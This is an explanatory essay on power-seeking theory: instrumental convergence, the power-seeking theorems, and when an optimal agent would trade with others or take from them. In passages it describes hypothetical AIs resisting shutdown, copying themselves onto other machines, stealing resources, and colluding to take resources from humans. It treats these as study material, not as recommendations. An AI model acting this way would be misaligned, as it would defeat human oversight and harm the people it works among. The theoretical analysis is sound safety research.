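# Do optimal agents isolate themselves and hoard resources, or form alliances?

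## What would it mean for an optimal agent to isolate itself, hoard or ally?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an optimal agent is one that chooses actions with the highest expected reward its circumstances allow. Since 2007, several researchers have argued that such agents would gather resources and protect themselves almost whatever their goals were. Readers often take this as a prediction that the agents would take what they could and exclude everyone else. Economists and game theorists also have many models in which entirely selfish agents gain by trading, sharing and forming alliances. The main difference between the two bodies of work is whether other agents are present, so it helps to begin with an agent that is alone.

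### One agent

A farmer has one field and a patch of woodland beside it. Each season the farmer either harvests one sack of grain per field or clears the woodland, which yields no grain that season but leaves two fields from then on. The grain can't be stored for later seasons. The farmer is the agent and the grain is the reward. "One field" and "two fields" are the states, and a rule that picks an action for each state is a policy. The states, the actions, the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

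The last part of the problem is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much later reward counts relative to present reward. At 0.9, a sack next season is worth 0.9 of a sack now, and a sack the season after that is worth 0.81. Harvesting the single field forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which comes to 10. Clearing first brings nothing now and two sacks every season afterwards, which is worth 18. The optimal policy, the one with the highest expected total, is therefore to clear. At a discount factor of 0.4, harvesting is worth about 1.67 and clearing about 1.33, so the optimal policy is to leave the woodland standing. The two options are equal at 0.5, and clearing is better at any higher discount factor.

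Nothing in the definition makes an optimal agent greedy. If the farmer eats one sack a season and has no use for a second, clearing a second field means losing a season's food for no gain, which isn't worthwhile at any discount factor below 1. But if bad weather makes each field fail one season in five, independently of the other, one field feeds the farmer in 80% of seasons and two fields in 96%. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying put is worth 8 and clearing is worth 8.64, so the farmer should clear the second field, despite never eating more than one sack a season.

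Arguments in the AI literature often rely on that last step, from a modest goal plus uncertainty to wanting more resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) gives an extreme example, in which an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32. The argument works only if the agent doesn't have to give up anything it values more to do the extra checking. The farmer with the unreliable fields does have to give up something to clear woodland, and at a discount factor of 0.8 would leave the trees alone.

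### A second agent

The farmer may also have a neighbour who could clear the same woodland. If the neighbour has fixed habits, the farmer can treat them as part of the environment, and the problem is still an MDP. If the neighbour is also working out a best reply, the farmer's optimal policy is undefined until we specify what the neighbour will do. Game theorists call this situation a game. Their standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Each agent is then behaving optimally given what the others do, but they may still do badly as a group, and a game can have more than one equilibrium.

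Suppose each farmer can respect a boundary down the middle of the woodland or try to seize it all. If both respect the boundary, each gets 3. If only one tries to seize the woodland, that farmer gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both try, they fight and each gets 1. Whatever the neighbour does, a farmer gets one more by seizing than by respecting the boundary, so the only equilibrium is for both to seize, which leaves each with 1 instead of 3. This is a social dilemma because each agent gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

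In another version of the story, the farmers can dig an irrigation ditch, but it takes two people. Each farmer earns 3 if they dig together, 0 for digging alone, and 1 for staying at home. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to dig, and also for both to stay at home. An optimal agent might therefore cooperate or isolate itself, depending on what it expects the other to do.

In a constant-sum game the payoffs always add up to the same total, as when people divide a fixed heap of grain. Two players in such a game have nothing to gain by cooperating, but with three players, two can agree to split the heap and leave the third with nothing. The boundary game is mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly clash and partly coincide. Its joint payoff is 2 when both players seize, 4 when one does and 6 when neither does. Alliances mostly arise in mixed-motive games, because players can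 gain both by agreeing and by cheating.

### Ties, holdings and exclusion

Isolation here means avoiding ties to others and dependence on them, regardless of how much the agent owns. Hoarding means gathering or holding more than present needs require. The farmer with two fields and only one person to feed is hoarding, but has a sensible reason to do so and nobody to deprive. Monopolisation means gaining control of a resource so that others are shut out of it. This does not require hoarding, since someone who controls the only well in a valley monopolises the water without storing any.

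An alliance is a relationship in which agents with separate goals help one another because each gains by it. A coalition is a group of agents that acts together, often against outsiders. Having separate goals matters more as a condition for software than for people. A thousand copies of one program, all with the same goal, can act as a coalition, but they are not allies in this sense, because they have no separate gains to exchange.

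How much an agent holds, whom it deals with and whom it shuts out are separate facts about it, so agents don't fall on a single scale from solitary hoarder to generous partner. The farmer who discounts steeply lives alone and takes little. A grain merchant holds far more than one household could eat because of ties to customers. The members of a cartel help one another at everyone else's expense, so they are allied and monopolising at once. Showing that an agent will gather a great deal therefore does not show that it will be alone.

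### How the dispute arose

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro started the modern argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present in a sufficiently advanced AI system unless something explicitly counteracts it. In a 2008 talk on the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it has reason to prevent that. Space, time, matter and free energy would help it play more, as they would help with almost any goal, so it has reason to acquire them. Its goal gives no weight to the people it might hurt. Omohundro concluded that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources.

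This settles little about how an agent would treat other agents. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, lists the ways of getting resources that others hold as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Under this argument, an agent would get the resources by whichever method works better, including trade. Omohundro's website also carried a slide deck, Self-Aware Systems' *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), which traces evolutionary steps from independent replicators to chromosomes and from solitary individuals to colonies. According to the slides, each new level needs some mechanism to make its parts cooperate, such as an immune system against cancer or police and courts against criminals.

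Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, because these would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom argues that even if people accumulate wealth largely for social reasons such as status, a superintelligence with no society around it would still have reason to acquire more than a modest amount of resources. Mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including backups and defences, and once the agent had built one self-reproducing space probe, further expansion would take almost no additional effort.

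This is a claim about a singleton, Bostrom's term for an agent with no significant rivals, which can settle global policy alone. Bostrom is much more careful about agents competing with others of similar power. Acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort, a latecomer may find everything already taken, and strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways he admits nobody fully understands. Even the tendency to preserve one's own goals has exceptions that arise only when there are other agents to deal with. An agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify it, because partners would otherwise refuse to deal with it. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a darker version, in which the agent also comes to want revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, in order to deter others.

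Mark Waser replied to Omohundro in 2008 that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, because cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals too. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, restates the case using humans as proof that this can happen. He argues that any agent with adequate foresight will see that ignoring others' interests works only until they retaliate. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman objected, as Waser reports, that an AI might be too powerful for others to threaten. Waser replies that many diverse agents outperform a single immense one, so sociability eventually wins even without a threat. The delay matters, because he concedes that a badly designed intelligence could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He also concedes that humans are restrained by a moral sense and not by rationality, which fits poorly with a claim about what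 intelligence alone would favour.

In "The Age of Virtuous Machines", a chapter of the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall uses the law of comparative advantage to argue that even AIs much more productive than people would gain by trading with them. In Hall's example, a fast worker makes eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and a slow neighbour, Joe, makes one of either. In an eight-hour day the fast worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys, and they swap 12 widgets for the 8 doohickeys. The fast worker ends up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe ends up with 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. In the time it takes to make one doohickey, the fast worker could make two widgets and Joe could make only one, so both gain at any exchange rate between one and two widgets per doohickey.

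The law guarantees a gain, but the gain can be arbitrarily small. If the fast worker became a hundred times faster at both tasks, the same swap would save eighteen seconds, which might be worth less than Joe's workshop.

Hall makes a better argument against plunder using World Bank figures from 2006. Natural resources made up about 26% of wealth per head in low-income countries but only 2% in high-income countries, where most of the rest was in education, skills and institutions. A conqueror can seize a mine more easily than a working legal system. Yet Hall also lists reasons for worry, chiefly that AIs may differ in ability far more than humans do, and that an early lead in acquiring resources could remove the pressure to reciprocate.

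Gathering resources can look fairly harmless when agents are roughly equal. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* estimates that one human-level AI would add so little to a field of 30,000 researchers that it would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware. The estimate assumes one AI with one person's output, so it poorly describes software that can run in thousands of copies.

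The physicist Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, expected AIs to leave Earth for good rather than conquer humanity or trade with it. Humans can live only in a thin shell of air around one planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into, so he thought they would leave much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley. Tipler's AIs are isolated from humanity yet enormously acquisitive, which the single scale would rule out. But abundant resources elsewhere don't by themselves give an AI a reason to leave nearby ones untouched. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, later answered Waser, Hall and Tipler with a model in which an agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would.

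### Optimal, trained and observed behaviour

Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides describe different kinds of agent. Bostrom's singleton is an ideal reasoner and Waser's humans are a product of evolution, so both descriptions could be right.

Once the environment and the rewards are fixed, what is optimal is a mathematical question. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many Markov decision processes, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applied decision theory to an agent with randomly selected desires and found, among other things, biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping those desires. Neither finding by itself settles whether the agent would do better with partners or without them.

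Training may not produce an optimal policy, as the farm example shows. Suppose a program learns to run the farm by trial and error, with a discount factor of 0.9, reliable fields and a use for every sack. Harvesting yields one sack immediately and clearing yields nothing at first, so a program that explores too little will settle on harvesting and never discover that clearing is worth 18 and harvesting only 10. Turner and colleagues leave the step from optimal policies to learned ones to future work. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that their results may have little bearing on which strategies a limited algorithm will find, though they expect a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser to strip a region of resources if it could work out how.

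People can only find out how current systems behave by observing them. A language model working as an agent first learned by predicting human text, which contains many fair bargains and many swindles, and further training then reshaped its behaviour. Nobody has written down a reward function for which its behaviour in a trading game would be optimal. Sharing in such a game is evidence about that model under its instructions, and doesn't refute a theorem about optimal policies. The theorem may not explain why a model grabs resources either, since the model may be copying the swindles in its training text.

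## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about a single agent?

Turner and colleagues start from some philosophers' view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals. A person tied to a chair has little power because almost any goal is harder to pursue from there. To quantify this, they fix the states, actions and transitions of a Markov decision process and leave the rewards open. They then ask how well an optimal agent would do from each state, averaged over many reward functions it might have.

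### How to calculate POWER

They write their measure in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, γ is the discount factor and R is a random reward function. V* is the highest total discounted reward that any policy can earn from s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average reward per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the simplest case, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1.

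A dead end is a state the agent can never leave. If its reward is r, staying there forever is worth r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, which averages 1/2 over the random reward functions, so a dead end has POWER 1/2.

In a state with two lasting options, the agent can stay where it is forever or move to a neighboring state and stay there. An optimal agent picks whichever has the higher reward. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so this state has POWER 2/3. In general, the largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

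Turner and colleagues' example graph also contains a state whose POWER is between these two. The agent can stay there or step to a neighbouring state that it must leave at once. If the neighbour has a higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. This state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at a discount factor of 0.9.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. This definition only compares two actions, and an agent may gain POWER at one step and give it up at the next.

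### What "most reward functions" means

These numbers depend on how likely each reward function is. If the agent were certain to value only the dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER of any state. To show that options bring power in general, Turner and colleagues needed a claim that holds regardless of how likely each reward function is.

The theorems define "most" reward functions by comparing reward functions within orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of reward functions produced by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. One action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if in every orbit at least as many members strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which ties count for neither side.

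The proof starts with a state whose options include a copy of the options at another state, as the state with two lasting options includes a copy of the dead end. Swapping the rewards of the matching states turns every reward function that made the smaller set of options better into one that makes the larger set better, and no two reward functions turn into the same one. So in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make the larger set better as make the smaller set better. If the larger set also contains a worthwhile option with no match in the smaller set, then in some orbits more reward functions make the larger set better.

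This holds at every discount factor, for the choice of actions as well as for POWER. For example, an agent crossing a room that contains a vase will tend not to smash the vase immediately, because that would leave it with strictly fewer options. But few environments contain exact copies of this kind, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result that applies more widely, about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent is the limiting case of patience, so only the state or cycle of states where it ends up matters, not what it earns along the way. If two actions lead to separate sets of these final states or cycles, and one set contains a copy of the other, then heading for the larger set is optimal under most reward functions.

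The best-known application is shutdown. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, and the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, average-reward optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, getting caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings within reach. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore make it optimal to dodge the ghost, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

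Optimal agents don't always go where POWER is highest. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, one state has POWER 3/4 and an alternative has POWER 2/3. The first state gives access to every ending available from the second, and to others, but going there is optimal for only a third of goals. For the rest, the agent can reach its favourite ending more directly. This is possible because POWER is an average, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many.

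### Living alone or joining others

Suppose a farmer must choose permanently between living alone and joining a village. Alone, the farmer can end up growing grain or keeping sheep, while in the village the farmer can end up as a miller, a brewer or a trader. These five ways of life are the final states. Their rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the farmer is patient enough that only the final state matters. This example meets the conditions of Turner and colleagues' theorem, though it doesn't come from them.

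Each of the five ways of life is equally likely to be the farmer's favourite, so joining the village is optimal for 3/5 of goals. It also gives POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for living alone. Counting the members of an orbit also gives 3/5, because five different rewards can be assigned to the five ways of life in 120 arrangements, and the highest reward falls on a village trade in 72 of them. A farmer with a discount factor close to 0 cares only about the first day in the cabin or the village, so each choice is optimal for half of goals.

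Now suppose the villagers veto any newcomer's attempt to become a brewer or a trader. The village then offers one way of life while solitude still offers two, so the theorem that supported joining now supports living alone. Joining is optimal for only 1/3 of goals, and its POWER falls to 1/2.

An uncertain veto gives a result in between. Suppose the villagers independently close each of those two trades to newcomers with some probability, and the farmer learns on arrival which are open. If that probability is one half, joining gives an expected POWER of about 0.65, slightly less than living alone. Joining gives more than living alone only if the probability is below about 41%.

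The theorem depends on how many outcomes each choice leaves open, whether or not those outcomes involve other agents. Whether an optimal agent tends to isolate itself or work with others depends on how many outcomes require partners and how many of those the partners can block. Predicting isolation from the theorem requires the additional premise that ties to other agents close off more outcomes than they open. That may be true in some environments, but it isn't part of the theorem.

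The example also depends on the farmer's choice being final. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can always get from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. If the farmer could walk back and forth between cabin and village before settling down, all five ways of life would be open from both places. A patient farmer would have POWER close to 5/6 in either, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the gap would be no more than 0.01. So the theorems are mainly relevant to ties that are hard to escape or hard to restore. Burning down the village would be hard to undo, but for a farmer free to come and go, it would increase POWER only if the cleared land made more than three new ways of life possible.

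Options are also of little use to an agent that can't find them. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that has a huge number of actions and learns about its world by trying them at random. In one state, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. A second state offers three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. An optimal agent would have POWER 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. The random searcher would almost certainly never find those two outcomes, so in practice it can do more in the first state. Similarly, an alliance adds nothing to the practical power of an agent that can't work out how to benefit from it.

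### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to agents that don't choose optimally. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings might be a utility function, a reward function used in training, or the position of a dial.

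The argument begins with a Pac-Man player that has three possible endings: death, a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, two of which give death the 10 and four of which give it to a fruit. Each assignment that leads a utility maximiser to die can be changed into two that lead it to survive, by swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's. Here the utility assignment is the setting, death is the smaller set of outcomes and the two fruits are the larger set. In general, if every setting that produces an outcome in the smaller set has n distinct variants that produce an outcome in the larger set, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller.

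The argument can also apply to players that don't maximise anything. For example, a player controlled by a six-position dial is retargetable from death to survival if it dies in position one and survives in the other five. The theorem doesn't apply to a player that dies at every setting, because that player isn't retargetable.

The result depends heavily on whether rewards are attached to actions or to later outcomes, as the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* illustrates. The player begins on a platform and has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. If rewards are attached directly to the first action, at least four times as many reward functions lead the agent to do something else as lead it to climb down. If rewards are attached to later outcomes, most reward functions make climbing down optimal, because death rules out nearly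 all other outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also as less useful in practice.

They then consider whether an agent will leave the game's first room within 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so an agent that plans perfectly for a particular final screen will leave under most reward functions. A trained agent will leave only if its training method explores well enough. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, so no choice of reward can direct it to anything outside. An algorithm that explores a few more rooms can find a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping the two values will send it out. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games like this one, can probably reach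 much more of the level, and so is even more retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, since people can aim a useful method at many tasks. If they are right, more capable agents will more often seek power. But the same reasoning applies to cooperation. If training never reveals what partners can provide, an agent can't learn to form alliances for those benefits. An agent that explores more widely during training may learn both how to cooperate and how to steal.

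### What happens when others respond

The theorems about optimal policies apply only to environments whose rules are fixed, as with the villagers' veto or the ghosts in Pac-Man. They don't apply if the farmer's threat to stay away might lead the villagers to drop their veto.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with a discount factor close to 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They extrapolate this from their theorems, and acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. In earlier experiments they cite, agents behaved adversarially when they minimised a human player's influence over the game and helpfully when they maximised it. An agent's effect on other people's options is separate from how many options it keeps for itself. Stavrianos later defined POWER for multiplayer games.

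The 2021 version of the paper became a chapter of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the thesis, Turner argues more boldly that agents with badly specified goals will compete with people, because "there are only so many resources to go around". He assumes this scarcity and doesn't derive it from the theorems. The thesis also opens with an imagined catastrophe, which Turner calls implausibly specific, in which AIs form alliances and seek power together. They are trained alongside one another and learn to value survival, resources and coalitions with other AIs, because all three improved their performance in training. They then collude and take what they need from humans.

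### Reward is not the agent's goal

Turner later became much more critical of his own results. He and Logan Riggs had explained an early version of the theorems in a 2019 blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In May 2023 he added a note at the top saying that the post's narrow technical claims were correct but that the post was "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He complained that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

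In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal by definition. In training, reward instead determines how the learning algorithm adjusts the network after each attempt. Turner and Tadepalli point out in a footnote that this doesn't guarantee the trained agent will pursue reward in situations unlike those it trained on. A robot that earned reward for stacking sacks of grain might acquire the goal of keeping the barn tidy, or it might have no general goal and simply stack sacks whenever it sees them. Counting reward functions therefore isn't the same as counting the goals that trained agents end up with.

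Counting the right things might not help much either, because training doesn't pick from the possibilities at random. Most of the functions that fit a neural network's training data perfectly would give wrong answers on new data, yet trained networks often do well on it. Turner and colleagues had already noted that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The remaining claim is that if training produces an agent that plans towards some goal, and nothing makes that goal unusually favourable to small sets of outcomes, the agent will tend to keep its options open.

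### Ranking options without knowing the goal

Philosophers have objected to the theorems even for ideal agents. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that the existing arguments are incomplete and tries to preserve what is right in them.

Tarsney's agents face decision trees that end in final outcomes, and their goals needn't take the form of discounted rewards. Each position in a tree gives the agent a choice of lotteries, which assign probabilities to the outcomes. An agent maximises the expected value of a random utility function. Tarsney assumes that the function is as likely as any shuffled version of itself, that no range of utilities is impossible and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

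In the simplest case, one position gives an agent more power than another because it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, though the additional lotteries may be of no use to it. If a position instead expands the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money or energy might, every agent that isn't indifferent to everything will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there. This is the best support in Tarsney's framework for the idea that agents would gather resources, but he warns that it is quite an idealisation to suppose that any resource helps with every goal.

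In real choices, one option rarely includes everything the other offers. A farmer who joins a village, for example, gains some possibilities and loses others. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues shuffle rewards. He finds that having more options sometimes doesn't increase the share of goals that favour a position. In his example, one choice gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The alternative lets the agent pick between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels A and B turns the first choice into the first of these lotteries, so the alternative then includes the first choice plus a second lottery. Yet an agent prefers the alternative only if it values B above A, which is true of half of all goals.

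Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every pair and still predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to do. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to 60% and leaves the other two at 20% each. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless gets an expected value of 1 from the first position and 0.8 from the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and two worthless gets 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second, so which position has more power depends on the agent's goals.

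Alliances can involve the same trade-off. Suppose a pact protects its members from one disaster but commits them to compromise on everything else. It suits an agent that would be happy with most outcomes, but an agent that wants one particular outcome might prefer to stay out and risk the disaster. We couldn't predict which choice an agent would make just by counting the options on each side.

The prediction becomes much stronger if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected utility maximiser, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that most such agents would be tempted to seek it unless the downsides were very large or they could already expect to do very well without it. If AI agents instead live among many others of comparable strength, as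 powerful people do today, seeking power will usually be risky and will rule out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Knowing that power is useful for most goals may then be little help in predicting how the agents will behave. Bostrom similarly limited his strongest claims to an agent with no significant rivals.

An agent can have absolute power without leaving anyone else with less power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. They all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different toppings and won't give way, because one person can then be sure of getting mushrooms only if nobody else can prevent it. Tarsney leaves for future work the question of when disempowering others is useful for most goals.

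## When would a powerful agent trade rather than take?

Tarsney left open the question of when an agent gains by disempowering others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer part of that question with a model in which the agent has one fixed goal, rather than the random goals of the earlier theorems. They ask what the agent will do to places that are not part of that goal.

### Cheap lunches

The model divides the universe into separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region and divides its resources among the regions. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and an action may use resources up, return them or yield new ones. Technology also counts as a resource. For instance, the agent might need a rocket before it can do anything in a distant region. The agent scores each region's final state and follows the plan with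 the highest total score.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score, so it acts there only for the sake of somewhere else. A null action is one that yields no new resources. A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action yields something new. If the plan needs no resources to begin with, it is a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to build and later pay it back. (Their formal definition is stricter, because the agent must recover its resources at every step. The panels qualify only if one step is long enough to cover the payback.)

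Suppose a region to which the agent is indifferent contains a cheap lunch that requires only resources some optimal plan leaves idle. By Theorem 1, at least one optimal plan then takes new resources from the region. This result is weak because the agent loses nothing by taking them but may not gain anything either. Theorem 2 adds the condition that the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, in which case every optimal plan takes something from the region. Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about the region to a limited extent. Every optimal plan still takes something if the gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference the region's state could make to the agent's score.

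"Takes something" is much weaker than "strips bare", and it can include buying. A merchant who trades cloth for a valley's grain has obtained new resources from the valley, so the trade is not a null action. The theorems show that an optimal agent won't ignore a region that has something useful that takes few resources to obtain, but they don't establish whether the agent will give anything in exchange.

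### A universe of six bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 1, 0 or X (burnt out). Burning a 1 or a 0 permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. The agent can spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1, or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region.

Suppose the agent's home region is 000, with a weight of 1, its neighbour's region is 101, and the agent starts with no energy. If it leaves the neighbour alone, it can score at most 1, by burning one of its own bits and using the energy to flip another. If it burns all three of the neighbour's bits, it can flip all three of its own and score 3, so an agent indifferent to the neighbour's region will do that.

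If the agent does value 1s in the neighbour's region, the best plan depends on their weight, w:

| Weight of the neighbour's 1s | Neighbour's region ends as | Home region ends as | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | XXX | 111 | 3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1X1 | 11X | 2 + 2w |
| Above 1 | 111 | 1XX | 1 + 3w |

If the neighbour wants the region to stay as 101, a higher weight can change what the agent does to the region but never makes the agent leave it alone. Leaving it intact scores at most 1 + 2w, which is always one less than burning the middle bit and keeping the two 1s. The example also shows that "something" can be as little as one bit. Theorem 3 applies here whenever w is below 2/3, but at a weight of 0.6 the agent takes only the middle bit.

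Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest thinking of humans as living in one such region. They argue that an agent that pushes the region to an extreme is unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because those preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. The theorems don't establish this premise about human preferences.

### Three optimists answered

Tipler expected AIs to leave Earth because there are far more resources elsewhere. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent chooses an action for every region at every step, so mining the asteroid belt doesn't stop it from also using Earth. They cite estimates that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the average square metre holds another 100 million joules in living matter. To show that an indifferent AI would leave this energy alone, Tipler would have to show that collecting it takes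 more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that hard to believe, given how readily humans have produced a surplus from the same land.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede more to Hall and Waser. The model predicts trade and cooperation as long as they are the easiest way to get resources out of the region where humans live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider it reasonable to assume this if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The assumption fails if the machine gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. The machine might then get far more by rearranging the region than by trading with the people there, for example by covering the land with robotic laboratories that humans couldn't remove.

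But this model represents other agents only as parts of regions, and the agent can predict how they will react. No agent in it makes threats, bargains or calls on allies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave competition between similarly powerful agents to future work, so we have to look elsewhere to learn how much stronger an agent must be before taking is better than trading.

### A break-even chance of victory

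The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose an agent could fight for a prize worth 100. Fighting would destroy 30% of the prize and cost the agent 10 whether it won or lost. Alternatively, it could accept a trade worth 40. If p is its chance of victory, fighting is better when

p × 70 − 10 > 40,

which means that p must exceed 50/70, or about 0.71. More generally, if the prize is V, fighting destroys a share d of it and costs c, and trade is worth T, the agent should fight only if

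p > (T + c) / ((1 − d) × V).

An agent with a 60% chance of winning would therefore trade, even though it would probably win. If trade were worth more than 60, even an agent certain to win would trade.

Hall's argument that a conqueror can't easily seize skills and institutions concerns d. If fighting destroyed 60% of the prize instead of 30%, even certain victory would be worth only 30, so the agent would trade. His argument from comparative advantage concerns T, which can be as small as the eighteen seconds that the fast worker saved. With T that small, a 15% chance of victory would be enough to make fighting worthwhile.

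### Why the weaker side doesn't just offer more

Suppose the two sides can divide the 100 however they like, instead of trading on a fixed offer, and that the owner would also use up 10 by fighting. If the attacker has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 53 from fighting and the owner expects −3. Both would be better off if the owner handed over 60 and kept 40. Even an attacker certain to win would get only 60 by fighting, so it would do better to accept 65. Fighting wastes half the prize, counting the damage and what both sides use up, so there is always a division that both prefer to fighting.

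In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon proved a general version of this for states. If state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB as shares of what is at stake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. The proof assumes that the sides can divide what they are disputing, and that they don't prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share of the same average value. War is therefore a puzzle, because rational enemies should be able to find one of these settlements and avoid the costs of fighting.

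One explanation for fighting is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has reasons to mislead. In Fearon's example, two parties can agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If both are sure they will win, each expects $80 and no split can satisfy them. They could share what they know, but being honest may hurt them. Before the war of 1904, Japanese leaders knew much better than the Russians how strong Japan's army had become. The Russians would have had no reason to believe an announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

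The other explanation, the commitment problem, applies even when both sides know everything. Suppose two neighbours share a harvest of 100 sacks every season. Their discount factor is 0.9, so the whole harvest forever is worth 1,000 sacks. A war would cost each of them 200, and the winner would keep all future harvests. The younger neighbour would win 30% of the time this season but 70% of the time from next season on. (The numbers are invented, but the model is Fearon's.)

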